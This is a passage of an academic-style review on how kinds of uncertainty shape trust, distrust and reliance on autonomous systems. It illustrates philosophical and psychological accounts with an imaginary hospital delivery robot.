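# Uncertainty, trust and distrust: how kinds and sources of uncertainty affect reliance on autonomous systems

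## What trust, distrust, reliance and uncertainty mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions without step-by-step human direction. Delivery robots, driverless cars and some medical software are autonomous to different degrees. People who work with such systems rarely know exactly what the systems will do, and psychologists, engineers and philosophers have studied how this incomplete knowledge affects people's willingness to depend on them. Researchers use the everyday words "trust", "distrust", "reliance" and "uncertainty" in different senses, so findings that seem to conflict sometimes concern different things.

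An imaginary hospital robot helps distinguish the terms. It carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards in a locked drawer, without an escort, and picks its own route through the corridors and lifts. A nurse on one ward has a patient who is due an antibiotic at ten o'clock. She can wait for the robot to bring it or fetch it from the pharmacy herself.

### Trust and its three parts

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people use or refuse automated equipment, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. By this definition, the nurse trusts the robot if she expects it to bring the antibiotic in time, does not know for certain that it will, and has something to lose if it does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*,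 people who had a guarantee that others would come through for them would not need to trust them. Trust requires dependence as much as uncertainty. A nurse whose patients need nothing from the pharmacy tonight may think highly of the robot, but she is not currently trusting it with anything.

The political theorist Russell Hardin treated trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. The nurse, who trusts, is the trustor, and the robot she trusts is the trustee. The third part expands from X to the context, which includes what she depends on the robot for, what she bases her trust on, and what she stands to gain or lose.

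The nurse may be uncertain about herself, the robot or the situation. After two late deliveries, she may not know whether she still trusts the robot or has merely got used to it. She may not know how often it fails, or what its makers built it to do when a lift breaks down. She may also not know whether an emergency upstairs is tying up the lifts tonight, or how much a twenty-minute delay would harm this patient. If the manufacturer published the robot's failure rate, it would resolve only one of these doubts. Trust also creates some uncertainty, because a nurse who trusts the robot does not follow it to check its progress.

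### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act or following its advice. Lee and See separate it from trust with a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this chain and reliance is a behaviour, so factors such as workload or the person's confidence in doing the job alone can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

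Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Suppose a patient needs a drug within four minutes, but sending the robot a request and loading its drawer takes six. The nurse trusts the robot completely but runs to the pharmacy anyway. Lee and See describe the same pattern among operators who trust their automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it. Now suppose the pharmacy counter closes at night and the robot brings everything. A nurse who thinks it is a poor machine still sends her orders through it, because her patients would otherwise go without their drugs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) likewise points out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

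A questionnaire about the robot measures trust, or at least what people report about it. A count of the nights on which nurses wait for the robot measures reliance, and neither measure can replace the other. Neither shows whether people rely on the robot at the right times. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI systems, use the term "appropriate reliance" only for accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. If the arrival time on the robot's display is right on 95 nights out of 100, a nurse who always believes it will do well on those 95 nights, but that doesn't show she can identify the other five.

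Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities can lead to misuse. In one of their examples, pilots left an autopilot in control while it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene as a faulty navigation system took them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust can lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

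Trust can match a machine's capabilities on average and still be wrong in particular situations. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how closely trust follows differences between the machine's functions and changes in its situation. If the robot is punctual by day but often gets stuck at night, when the fire doors are shut, a nurse whose trust matches its average performance will trust it too little by day and too much at night.

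### Distrust, mistrust and having no attitude

Distrust is an expectation that the other party is unreliable or ill-disposed, with a wish not to depend on it. It differs from a lack of trust. A visitor who steps aside to let the robot pass has no opinion of it, and neither trusts nor distrusts it. A nurse who distrusts it phones the pharmacy to check what went into the drawer, counts the tablets on arrival and keeps asking for a human porter. A count of the people who never use the robot would include both of them without distinguishing between them.

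Many speakers use "mistrust" and "distrust" interchangeably. Those who separate them usually use "mistrust" for suspicion or doubt and "distrust" for a settled conviction. The nurse who wonders whether somebody could open the robot's drawer on the way mistrusts the robot, and would distrust it once convinced that somebody could.

Lee and See use "distrust" more narrowly, to mean trust that falls short of the automation's real capabilities. By this definition, a nurse who happily uses an excellent robot every day would count as distrusting it if she thought it slightly less capable than it is. If the robot were bad and she expected nothing but trouble from it, she would count as well calibrated. The definition suits a designer who wants to know whether people undervalue a product, but it leaves out the attitude that theories of distrust set out to explain, which includes vigilance and a wish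 to be free of the other party.

### Performance, process and purpose

Following earlier work by Lee and Moray, Lee and See give three bases for trust in automation, such as the nurse's trust in the robot.

Performance is what the machine does, and covers its reliability, predictability and ability to achieve the user's goals. The nurse judges it from the record of past deliveries. Process is how the machine works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. She can judge process if she knows, for instance, that the robot plans a new route when a corridor is blocked. Purpose is why the designers built the machine, and whether people are using it as intended. If the robot was designed to carry tablets and dressings, and a manager now uses it for blood samples that must stay cold, the nurse can learn very little from a perfect record with tablets about how well it will deliver the samples.

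The three bases parallel the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another. The parallel is weakest for purpose. A colleague can mean well by the nurse, but with the robot she has to go on its designers' intention, and whether she credits it with a good purpose will often depend on whether anyone has told her what they intended.

People also infer one basis for trust from another. They may infer from a good record that the mechanism is sound, or from a known purpose that the system is likely to perform well. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be sturdy when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. A nurse who knows only the robot's delivery record has no other reason to trust it after a bad week, whereas one who also knows that it stops whenever a trolley blocks its way can take a delay as a sign that it is working properly.

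Malle and Ullman divide trust differently, based on how ordinary people use words related to trust. According to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), they found that people's judgements fall under four headings (reliable, capable, sincere and ethical), which combine into performance trust and moral trust, and that people care mostly about performance when judging machines. Purpose involves both kinds of trust, because whether the drawer suits blood samples is a technical question, while whether the company behind the robot puts patients before sales is a moral one.

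### Kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" covers several conditions that are easily confused. Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities. After ten thousand deliveries by a robot, the hospital knows that one in two hundred arrives late, but not whether tonight's will. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities, or the outcomes themselves, are only vaguely known. A new robot has no delivery record, so the hospital might know only that its rate of late deliveries is somewhere between one in a thousand and one in twenty. Conflict arises when sources contradict one another, as when the manufacturer says the rate is exactly one in a thousand and the hospital's engineer says it is one in twenty. A nurse would have the same lowest and highest rates in both cases, and experimenters have tested whether people still react differently to ambiguity and conflict.

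Uncertainty can also be classified by whether more information would reduce it. Reducible uncertainty, which the technical literature calls epistemic, comes from missing knowledge. For example, the nurse does not know whether the robot's map includes the new wing, but she could find out. Irreducible, or aleatory, uncertainty comes from variability in the event itself. The nurse cannot learn from studying the robot whether a visitor will leave a wheelchair in front of the lift at five to ten. These categories can overlap with the earlier ones. Ambiguity about a new robot, for instance, is reducible because it shrinks as the robot makes more deliveries.

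Sample-space ignorance is a deeper form of uncertainty because the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete. The nurse can imagine a late delivery, a wrong delivery and a robot stuck in a lift. If the software can also fail in ways that not even its programmers have thought of, she can't assign those failures a probability, vague or precise, because she can't identify them as outcomes.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine at all

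Many philosophers would object to how the nurse's attitude has been described so far, because they think she can rely on the robot but cannot trust it. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) adopt the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of reliance, which says that to rely on something to do a task is to act on the supposition that it will do it. People rely on seat belts and heating systems in this sense. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that trust requires something more, but they disagree about what.

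Annette Baier, whose work shaped the modern discussion, held that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other party's goodwill. This is why people may feel betrayed when a friend fails them but only disappointed when an alarm clock does. Zanotti and colleagues set out the argument that follows for machines. It holds that an entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or honours moral obligations to the trustor. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so on this argument they cannot be trustworthy. They cannot be untrustworthy either, because neither term applies to them.

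In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) uses this reasoning to criticize the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had recommended that people build a relationship of trust with AI. AI satisfies only the "rational" account of trust among those Ryan considers, and he holds that this account really describes reliance. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI draws responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

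Another reason, probably the best on this side, comes from what trust is for. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) holds that trust helps people cope with their vulnerability to others because the trustee can respond to being trusted. A nurse who tells the pharmacist "I'm counting on you" gives him a reason to take more care, but saying it to the robot changes nothing. She should therefore trust the people who built and run the robot, who can respond to her trust and answer for failures.

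Defenders of trust in machines can reasonably reply that trust is reliance without monitoring. According to Ferrario and colleagues, as reported by Zanotti and colleagues, a physician first relies on a medical AI while still gathering evidence about its performance, and comes to trust it when they stop. Similarly, suppose two nurses are waiting for a robot. One checks its position on a screen every minute, while the other gets on with her work. They rely on the robot equally, but their attitudes differ, and the second nurse stands to be harmed more if the robot fails. It makes sense to call her attitude trust, whether or not the robot has motives.

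The account has an awkward consequence for Baier's example of the people of Königsberg, who supposedly relied on Immanuel Kant's regular walks. They would count as trusting him if they stopped checking whether he was punctual, even though he had promised them nothing and might not have known they were watching.

Viehoff (2023) contrasts philosophers' person-centred model of trust with ordinary speech, in which people comfortably assess the trustworthiness of AI systems. Viehoff also makes a point that critics tend to miss: if the model is right that nobody can trust a machine, then nobody can distrust one either. People could only choose not to rely on it, at a time when large companies release technology that users can hardly inspect or avoid. Viehoff thinks losing distrust would matter more than the risk that talk of trusting machines makes people gullible, but concedes that this is partly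 an empirical question.

Neither side has a conclusive argument. The critics are persuasive about responsibility, since a robot cannot be held responsible for a missed dose, but their opponents describe the nurse's state of mind better. Zanotti and colleagues propose treating trust in people and trust in AI as separate notions with a common core, which preserves most of what each side wants.

Research on uncertainty doesn't have to settle whether a nurse can trust a robot or only have confidence in it as a tool, because the two sides agree on the facts the research needs. The nurse expects something of the robot, could be wrong, and has a patient who will suffer if she is. An experimenter can tell one group of nurses that the failure rate is one in two hundred, give another group only a vague range, then ask both what they expect and record who waits for the robot. If the vague range makes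 fewer nurses wait, that finding holds whichever word is used for their expectation. The choice of word matters more when the doubt is about the robot's purpose. A nurse who suspects that the robot reports on her ward's drug use is suspicious of the hospital's managers or the manufacturer, and an experimenter who asks only about "the robot" may not find out whom she distrusts.

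## How trust exchanges one uncertainty for another

Writers on trust claim both that it reduces uncertainty and that it presupposes uncertainty. A nurse who trusts the delivery robot can stop wondering whether the ten o'clock antibiotic will come, but a nurse who knew for certain that it would come would have no need to trust the robot. The two claims seem to conflict, but the psychologist Michael Smithson accepts both. He thinks they concern different uncertainties, and that a person who trusts takes on one in return for less of the other.

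### Trust as a way to reduce uncertainty

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave an influential version of the first claim. Many futures are possible, but only one will happen, and nobody can think them all through. Frederiksen (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Trust*, explains that in Luhmann's view, people experience this excess of possibilities as uncertainty. Trust and mistrust are both ways of coping with it, but trust takes less effort because the person trusting doesn't have to investigate or calculate.

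The robot's lift might stick, its battery might fail, or a pharmacist might load the wrong drug. A nurse who prepared for every such failure would have little time for her patients. If she trusts the robot, she plans her evening around a delivery at ten. The lift is still just as likely to stick, but she has stopped planning for it.

Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguishes trust from confidence by whether the person considers an alternative, regardless of how probable disappointment is. People out for a Sunday walk are confident that no car will leave the road and hit them. They neglect the possibility because it is rare and because they don't know what else to do. Hiring a babysitter takes trust, because the parents could give up their evening and stay at home. People blame something outside themselves when their confidence is disappointed, but after misplaced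 trust they have to consider their own part in it and may regret the choice.

By day, the nurse could walk to the pharmacy, so sending the robot is a choice she might regret, and she needs trust to make it. Her patient, who has never wondered how tablets reach the ward, has only confidence. At night, the pharmacy counter is closed, so the nurse has no alternative and can have at most confidence in the same robot. Luhmann thinks that one attitude can turn into the other. Elections, for example, turn some political confidence into trust, which reverts to confidence if voters decide that their ballots change nothing. Similarly, a hospital that put a human porter on the night shift would make the nurses' attitude to the robot a matter of trust or distrust without altering the robot. Luhmann adds that people feel alienated when they must take part in a system in which they lack confidence, which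 fairly describes the night nurse who thinks the robot is a poor machine but uses it anyway.

Luhmann also holds that trust is possible only where the potential damage may be greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise, in his view, the person would just calculate that the risk was acceptable and go ahead. The robot saves the nurse a ten-minute walk, but its failure could make her patient miss a dose, so delivering the antibiotic meets his condition, while delivering clean pillowcases would not.

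The condition seems too strict. Suppose the robot could fetch a drug from another building, saving the nurse an hour if it succeeded and delaying her twenty minutes if it failed. After a failure she could still regret having sent it, and Luhmann's distinction otherwise depends on regret. Comparing only the sizes of the loss and the gain also leaves out their probabilities, which the sociologist James Coleman included in a formula for when trusting is worth the risk.

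### Trust as something that needs uncertainty

Gambetta (1988), in *Can we trust trust*, defined trust as a level of subjective probability, meaning how likely a person thinks it is that someone else will perform an action. The person judges this before they can monitor the action, or regardless of whether they ever could, and when the action affects what they themselves do. At a quarter to ten, the nurse might put the chance of a punctual delivery at 95 per cent and start changing another patient's dressing on that basis. Her trust, in this sense, ends once she has the antibiotic in her hand, because she then knows it has arrived and has no probability left to judge.

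A single probability may leave out too much of what trust involves. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals, and that the trustor needs a theory of the trustee's mind. The need for a theory of mind suits people better than robots, but trust in either involves more than a probability. Two nurses may both put a robot's chance of completing a delivery at 95 per cent, one because she has counted its past deliveries and the other because she believes it has a spare battery. If they learn that it has no spare battery, only the second has a reason to change her estimate.

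The organization theorist Guido Möllering thinks that even a full set of reasons does not completely explain trust. He takes the idea from Georg Simmel, who wrote about a century ago that trust lies between knowledge and ignorance and also contains something like faith. In *The Leap of Faith*, Möllering (2006) groups the usual explanations of trust under reason, routine and reflexivity. The nurse has reason to trust the robot if its record is good. She trusts it out of routine if everyone on the ward has sent orders through it for years. Reflexivity covers trust that people build through their own dealings, as she might by letting the robot carry dressings first and drugs later.

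Möllering tests these explanations on film crews, whose members must work together immediately although many have never met. Each member knows that the others also need the film to succeed, each has a familiar role, and they can begin cautiously and raise the stakes within hours. None of this guarantees that the camera operator is competent or committed, but the crew members have to act anyway. They treat the uncertainty and vulnerability they cannot remove as if they had already been resolved in their favour, which Möllering calls "suspension".

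Gambetta's nurse therefore keeps the remaining 5 per cent in her estimate, while Möllering's nurse knows about it but carries on as though it were not there. Möllering calls the suspended uncertainty "irreducible", but he means whatever doubt the trustor is left with, including doubt about other people's intentions, which more information might partly remove. Suspension is also hard to observe, because a nurse will get on with the dressing whether she has suspended a small doubt or judged it too small to matter.

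### What the trustor gives up and gets

In Smithson's account, the trustor gives up outcome uncertainty, which means not knowing whether the desired result will be reached. The nurse wants her patient to have the antibiotic at ten, but she has other patients to look after. If she plans to fetch it herself, she knows exactly how she will do it but not whether she will get away in time.

She then hands the task to the robot. To trust it, she has to stop watching it at least part of the time and stop directing how it does the job. If she followed it down the corridor or approved each turn on a screen, she would be nearly as busy as if she had gone herself.

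If the robot is good at its job, her outcome uncertainty falls. Suppose she could fetch the drug in time on 80 out of 100 busy evenings, and the robot manages 95. But her means uncertainty rises, because she has let the robot decide how to fetch the drug. It may take the east lift or the west one, call at two other wards first, or wait ten minutes behind a bed. Both of the original claims therefore hold. Trust reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and it creates uncertainty about the means, which the trustor has to tolerate.

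The exchange matters more for autonomous systems than for simpler equipment. A nurse who sends drugs through a hospital's pneumatic tubes knows which way the canister will go. A robot that chooses its own route can get round a blocked corridor, so it may arrive more often, but this freedom also makes its behaviour harder to predict. When designers give a machine more discretion to improve its results, its users know less about how it gets them.

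According to Smithson, the exchange is worthwhile only if the trustor finds doubt about the means so much easier to bear than doubt about the outcome that the difference justifies the risk. The nurse probably does when the robot is bringing an antibiotic, since she doesn't care which lift it takes. She might feel differently about morphine, because a robot that parks for ten minutes in a public corridor gives someone time to force the drawer open. When the means also matter, a high rate of punctual delivery is not enough to make the exchange worthwhile.

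Trusting the robot, unlike trusting a pharmacist, gives it no reason to take more care. The nurse's outcome uncertainty falls because the robot is capable and she lets it do the job, and her trust helps by freeing her attention. If she wrongly believes the robot is capable, she will feel less uncertain about the outcome even though the patient is now less likely to get the drug on time.

Trust also differs from a contract because it involves giving up knowledge and control. The hospital's contract with the manufacturer might require 99 deliveries in 100 to arrive on time, allow the hospital to inspect the records, and set a penalty for failure. The manager who enforces it keeps much of the knowledge and control that the nurse gives up, so the manager needs less trust, but still depends on the records being accurate. Drawing on a publisher's diary of negotiating a book deal with a prominent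 politician, Möllering (2005) treats trust and control as two sides of one relationship. People form expectations both from the constraints on others and from the chance that others will act well or badly. Neither source gives certainty, so the publisher still had some doubt to suspend, however carefully he drafted the deal.

Distrust also creates unknowns, because people who distrust someone have a motive to keep secrets from them. But Smithson's exchange occurs only with trust, because the trustor accepts the new uncertainty to get a result.

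### Whether people experience trust as a risk

Luhmann and Smithson both describe a trustor who takes a risk and could say that they are taking one. In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen (2014) tested whether people's own accounts of trusting fit that description. In 2009 and 2010 he interviewed 19 people in Denmark, aged 23 to 72, for 90 to 120 minutes each. He recruited them through a school, a social services department, a homeless shelter and acquaintances of his contacts. People who are asked why they trust someone tend to give reasons to avoid looking gullible, so he instead asked the interviewees how their trust in friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers differed.

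The people Frederiksen spoke to rarely described making decisions. When they did weigh up a risk, they were usually about to decide not to trust. Frederiksen concluded that trust and risk are alternative ways of dealing with uncertainty. People in a state of risk consider possible outcomes and what they might regret, while people in a state of trust don't find the same uncertainty threatening and don't think about regret.

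People protected their trust by keeping risky matters apart from it, which Frederiksen calls "risk compartmentalisation". Some did this in advance, like Carl, who kept money out of his friendships and so never had to judge whether a friend would repay him. Others did it as a situation arose. When Leon lent his brother 60,000 euros, he agreed that his brother could wait to repay it until he was back on his feet, so that a failure to repay could not make the loan a bad decision.

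Yvonne's story shows trust giving way to risk. She had run out of petrol, and a man offered to drive her to a petrol station. She thought this was kind and got in. She thought about what might happen only after that, and she asked him to pull over, although she had learned nothing new about him. Frederiksen argues that if she had decided to take a risk when she accepted the lift, the danger would not have surprised her a few minutes later.

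Frederiksen found an exception among close relations. Carol knew that one of her brothers did not repay loans and that another broke agreements, but she chose to put up with it because the relationships mattered more to her. He classes this as accepting vulnerability, which he counts as a form of risk, though many people would call it trust.

If Frederiksen's account is right, the trustor may make Smithson's exchange without noticing it. Frederiksen separates what an observer can see, that trust may always turn out to be misplaced, from what trusting is like for the trustor. An observer can say that the nurse has accepted doubt about the means in return for less doubt about the outcome, while the nurse may only be aware of having sent for the antibiotic. This makes it harder to apply Smithson's requirement that the trustor view the exchange as worth the risk. A habitual trustor may have viewed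 it that way once, when the robot was new, or never.

Nineteen interviews can show that people sometimes trust this way, but not how often. People may also forget that they once deliberated, after a habit has formed. Frederiksen left out trust in institutions and systems because he expected the experience to differ, so applying his findings to robots is speculative. A nurse meeting her first delivery robot has none of the familiarity the Danish interviewees drew on. She might well start by weighing the risk and stop after some months of punctual deliveries.

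### Machines that record everything

A nurse can't see a human porter once he leaves the pharmacy, but a robot can transmit its position continuously and record every door it passes, so the nurse can use it without giving up surveillance. If trusting involves giving up surveillance, such machines might seem to make trust unnecessary or impossible.

A record reduces uncertainty only if somebody looks at it. Goeschl and Jarke describe trustors who cannot freely observe what a trustee does and must choose between staying uninformed and monitoring, which they define as deliberate action to remedy a lack of information. A tracking screen makes monitoring easy, but a nurse must still decide whether to use it. If she chooses not to open it, she knows as little about the robot's route as she would about a porter's. Even constant monitoring removes only some of her means uncertainty, because she can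 learn little about what the robot will do at the next blocked corridor by watching a dot move across a floor plan.

Several philosophers think that monitoring someone beyond some point rules out trusting them. Annette Baier compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive having its roots inspected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home after work, but secretly follows them the whole way to make sure. The follower no longer seems to trust the driver, because trusting someone means remaining exposed to a risk, or at least behaving like someone who accepts that exposure, and the follower is trying to end it.

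A glance in the mirror would not destroy trust, so the argument needs a threshold for how much checking would, and nobody has specified one convincingly. It helps to distinguish making a betrayal less likely from making it less harmful. A parent who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance reduces the harm from a crash and can still trust the teenager. A parent who follows in a second car is trying to prevent the crash. By the same reasoning, a nurse who keeps an emergency dose on the ward can trust the robot, while a nurse who watches the screen with her hand on the phone cannot. An engineer who reads the robot's records once a month is harder to place, because he hopes to prevent future failures but does nothing about tonight's delivery.

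Part of the argument's appeal comes from relations between people. The driver would be hurt to find out that a friend had checked on them, and the friendship might suffer, but checking on a robot can't insult it. For robots, the argument is therefore only about the trustor's state of mind, which evidence from users can inform.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers and that they double-checked its information before acting on it. The two ratings were practically unrelated (correlation .01, 95 per cent confidence interval −.15 to .17), whereas people who trusted more should have checked less if checking were a sign of low trust. About two thirds agreed that they double-checked. One respondent said they usually trusted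 the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but always checked its response anyway. Pyae compares the practice to proofreading, which careful writers do whatever they think of the draft.

The result is weaker than the title suggests. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and relied on people's reports of what they do. Most respondents were students, and many were in computing or engineering. When Pyae removed five people who gave the same answer to every item, the correlation between trust and checking moved to −.12, and the lower end of its interval was −.28. Trusting users may therefore check somewhat less than others. A general question about trust could also hide differences between tasks, since 68 per cent said they always checked factual content but only 37 per cent said they always checked creative ideas.

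The survey cannot refute the philosophers, who could answer that people who always check a chatbot rely on it without trusting it, even if they report trusting it. Those who define trust as reliance without monitoring would agree. On Lee and See's definition, a person can trust and still check, but each check reduces what the person is vulnerable to. Someone who looks up every date in a chatbot's answer no longer trusts it for the dates, but may still trust it not to have left out anything important. A nurse who counts the tablets on arrival no longer trusts the robot for the contents of the drawer, but still trusts it to arrive. She may also be counting because hospital rules require it, so an observer cannot tell from the count alone whether she distrusts the robot.

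### Whether trust only hides uncertainty

A critic can object that trust reduces uncertainty only in the trustor's mind. People do not know exactly where their knowledge ends, and bias and illusion can distort their guesses about whom to trust. Trust lets them act as though the gaps in their knowledge were not there, and they may do worse than if they had stayed in doubt. If the lifts fail one night, a doubtful nurse might send a colleague to the pharmacy at twenty to ten, while a trusting one finds out at ten that the antibiotic has not come. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were almost certain of their position before the ship ran aground.

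The objection weakens the simple claim that trust reduces uncertainty. It does less to weaken the claim that trust exchanges one uncertainty for another, since Smithson says that the trustor accepts new unknowns and runs a risk in doing so, but never that total uncertainty falls. The example of the failed lifts also leaves out the drawbacks of doubt. A nurse who doubts the robot sends a colleague away from the ward even on the nights when the robot would have come, and other patients wait.

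This reply works only if the trustee makes the desired outcome more likely, and the nurse cannot judge that from how certain she feels. Somebody, not necessarily the nurse, has to compare the robot's punctuality with what the staff could manage without it, and repeat the comparison when the building or the software changes. If the engineer reads the records each month and tells the ward when deliveries start running late, the nurse can leave the screen closed tonight and finish the dressing.

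## How distrust arises from uncertainty and adds to it

A nurse who has stopped trusting a delivery robot may simply expect less of it, or she may see it as a threat. Researchers disagree about whether the second attitude is just a stronger form of the first. The answer affects how to restore her trust, because a better delivery record might raise her expectations without easing a suspicion that the robot is there to spy on her ward.

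### Whether distrust is just very low trust

The simplest view puts trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale, so that whatever lowers one raises the other. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of interpersonal Trust*, contrast this with the two-dimensional view of Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), who argued in *Trust and distrust* that a person can trust and distrust someone at the same time. The 1998 paper defined distrust as "confident negative expectations" about another's conduct, which include fear, a tendency to suspect sinister intentions and a wish to protect oneself, according to *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025).

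The two-dimensional view is attractive mainly because working relationships have many parts. A nurse may trust a pharmacist completely with doses but distrust him with anything she says about her manager. A questionnaire that averaged the two attitudes would give her the same middling score as a nurse who had barely met him.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit held that nobody can both trust and distrust a person in the same matter, and D'Cruz agrees in the handbook chapter *Trust and Distrust*. The nurse, for example, doesn't both trust and distrust the pharmacist about doses. Her case therefore shows that people trust others with particular things. A single scale could capture this if she filled it in once for doses and once for gossip.

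Studies only partly support the view that trust and distrust are two separate dimensions. Saunders and colleagues gave 56 people in two organizations a card-sorting task and in-depth interviews. The card sorts offered little support for trust and distrust existing together, but suggested that they could still be separate attitudes. Interviewees associated the two with different expectations and outward signs. Rusk (2019) surveyed over 100 undergraduates and found that trust and distrust each affected their willingness to transact. Sorting the students into the combinations of high and low trust and distrust that Lewicki and colleagues describe produced too few results to interpret. Distrust may therefore differ in kind from low trust, even if people rarely feel both trust and distrust about the same thing.

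Ullmann-Margalit was more interested in the gap between trust and distrust, where people have neither attitude, like the visitor who merely steps aside for the robot. Paul Faulkner objects that people who lose trust in someone are left with distrust. D'Cruz replies that they may lose trust because they discover that their evidence was worthless. If the nurse learns that the robot's excellent record belongs to an earlier model, she loses her reason to trust the new one but gains no reason to distrust it.

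Katherine Hawley also leaves room between trust and distrust, defining both in terms of commitment. In her account, we trust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be offensive to say that she distrusts them about it, because they never committed to buying any. Similarly, someone who regularly eats a colleague's leftover lunch has no grounds for feeling betrayed on the day the colleague finishes it.

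Hawley's account explains why we owe people an apology for wrongly distrusting them but not for wrongly predicting their appetite. Hawley also thinks that inanimate objects merit neither trust nor distrust, so the nurse could distrust only the manufacturer, which promised punctual deliveries.

D'Cruz doubts that believing someone has a commitment, and not relying on them to meet it, is enough for distrust. He describes a financier who has bought insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and does not rely on them to repay, but he hopes they will default. It seems odd to say he distrusts them. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be essentially a defensive response to someone as a threat, and the borrowers' default does not threaten the financier.

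### Being unsure whether to trust

Hawley's account, like Baier's, is what Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, calls a "Reliance plus" account. Such accounts define trust as reliance with something added that leaves the trustor open to betrayal. Distrust is then non-reliance with the same addition. These definitions allow four positions: trust, distrust, reliance without trust, and non-reliance without distrust.

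| | Relies on the other | Does not rely on the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to betrayal** | Trust | Distrust |
| **Not open to betrayal** | Mere reliance | Mere non-reliance |

Kirton argues that these accounts must be wrong because people can be in a fifth position. In his example, an office worker quickly comes to trust a new colleague, Sophie. Then Sophie behaves oddly at the shared fridge and makes harsh remarks about people the worker respects. The worker no longer trusts her but would find "distrust" too strong a word. The worker starts to distrust her some weeks later, after lunches disappear and Sophie gives a long, insincere explanation. In between, the worker's attitude belongs in the top row because Sophie could still betray the worker by stealing a lunch. But it is neither trust nor distrust.

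Kirton argues that defenders of the four positions can't explain the worker's uncertainty as a mixture of trust and distrust. Trusting Sophie with some things and distrusting her with others wouldn't explain it, because the worker can be unsure about a single thing, such as whether Sophie would take the lunch. Trusting and distrusting her about that at the same time would mean both relying and not relying on her, which is a contradiction. Switching back and forth is also an unlikely explanation, because people who are unsure of someone don't usually notice themselves switching. The uncertainty can't be mild distrust either, since the worker still leaves food in the fridge and so relies on Sophie.

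If the worker relies on Sophie and is open to betrayal, the worker trusts her under the definition. A defender could call this trust with little confidence, a reply that Kirton dismisses too quickly. But the definition would then not distinguish the worker's happy first week from the uneasy third week, and a theory of trust ought to explain that change.

The defender could instead move the uncertainty into the bottom row. People who keep an open mind seem to step back from a relationship to assess it, and perhaps this means they cannot be betrayed. Kirton compares the worker with Kant's neighbours in Königsberg. If Kant's walks became irregular, the neighbours would wonder only whether they could still tell the time by them, whereas the worker wonders what sort of person Sophie is and what she intends. Wondering about this does not protect the worker, because it would still be a betrayal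 if Sophie took the lunch.

Kirton also considers adding a third column for people who neither rely nor fail to rely, and rejects it because a person must do one or the other. Reliance can be partial, though. A nurse who sends the robot but keeps an emergency dose on the ward relies on it less than one who keeps nothing. But the extra column would not fix the definition, because partial reliance and uncertainty can each occur without the other. The nurse may keep the dose only because hospital rules require it, while the office worker is unsure of Sophie and still leaves the whole lunch in the fridge.

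The argument therefore succeeds against definitions of trust based on reliance, but not against accounts like Gambetta's, which treat trust as a probability and so allow middle values. However, a middle value alone would not distinguish mixed evidence from no evidence.

Kirton concludes that trust can mean either actively relying on someone or being in a state of assurance about them. Distrust is the opposite of assurance, a wariness about the other person's motives. He imagines that Donald Trump has promised to bring Angela Merkel antacid tablets for a meeting, but she arrives with her own. If she found them in her jacket on the way, she doesn't distrust him. If she brought them because she suspected that he wanted her to suffer indigestion in public, she does. She doesn't rely on him in either case, but she is wary of him only in the second. Under Hawley's definition, Merkel in the first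 case would distrust Trump when she found the tablets and trust him again if she lost them.

People can also be wary of someone they rely on. MacKenzie and Moore (*As if trust*, 2024) point out that people may decide to act as if they trust despite good reasons for distrust, and that the added risk may be worth taking. The night nurse who has to use the robot despite her low opinion of it is in a similar position. However, defining distrust as wariness about motives is too narrow for her case, since she may be wary only because the robot keeps getting stuck.

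### From doubt about intentions to secrecy

*Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies* (Duenas-Cid and Calzati, 2023) reports Kühne's argument that trust may need no proof of trustworthiness, only a lack of evidence against it, whereas a few well-chosen pieces of information can arouse distrust. According to Schul and colleagues, whom Paaßen and colleagues quote, people distrust when they feel unable to take what others say and do at face value, usually because they see a conflict of interests.

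Suppose a nurse hears that the robot records how much morphine each ward orders. She suspects that managers will use the figures to accuse her ward of waste. She is still only unsure of their intentions, but she becomes watchful. She asks colleagues what else the robot records, and sends a human porter instead of the robot when she can.

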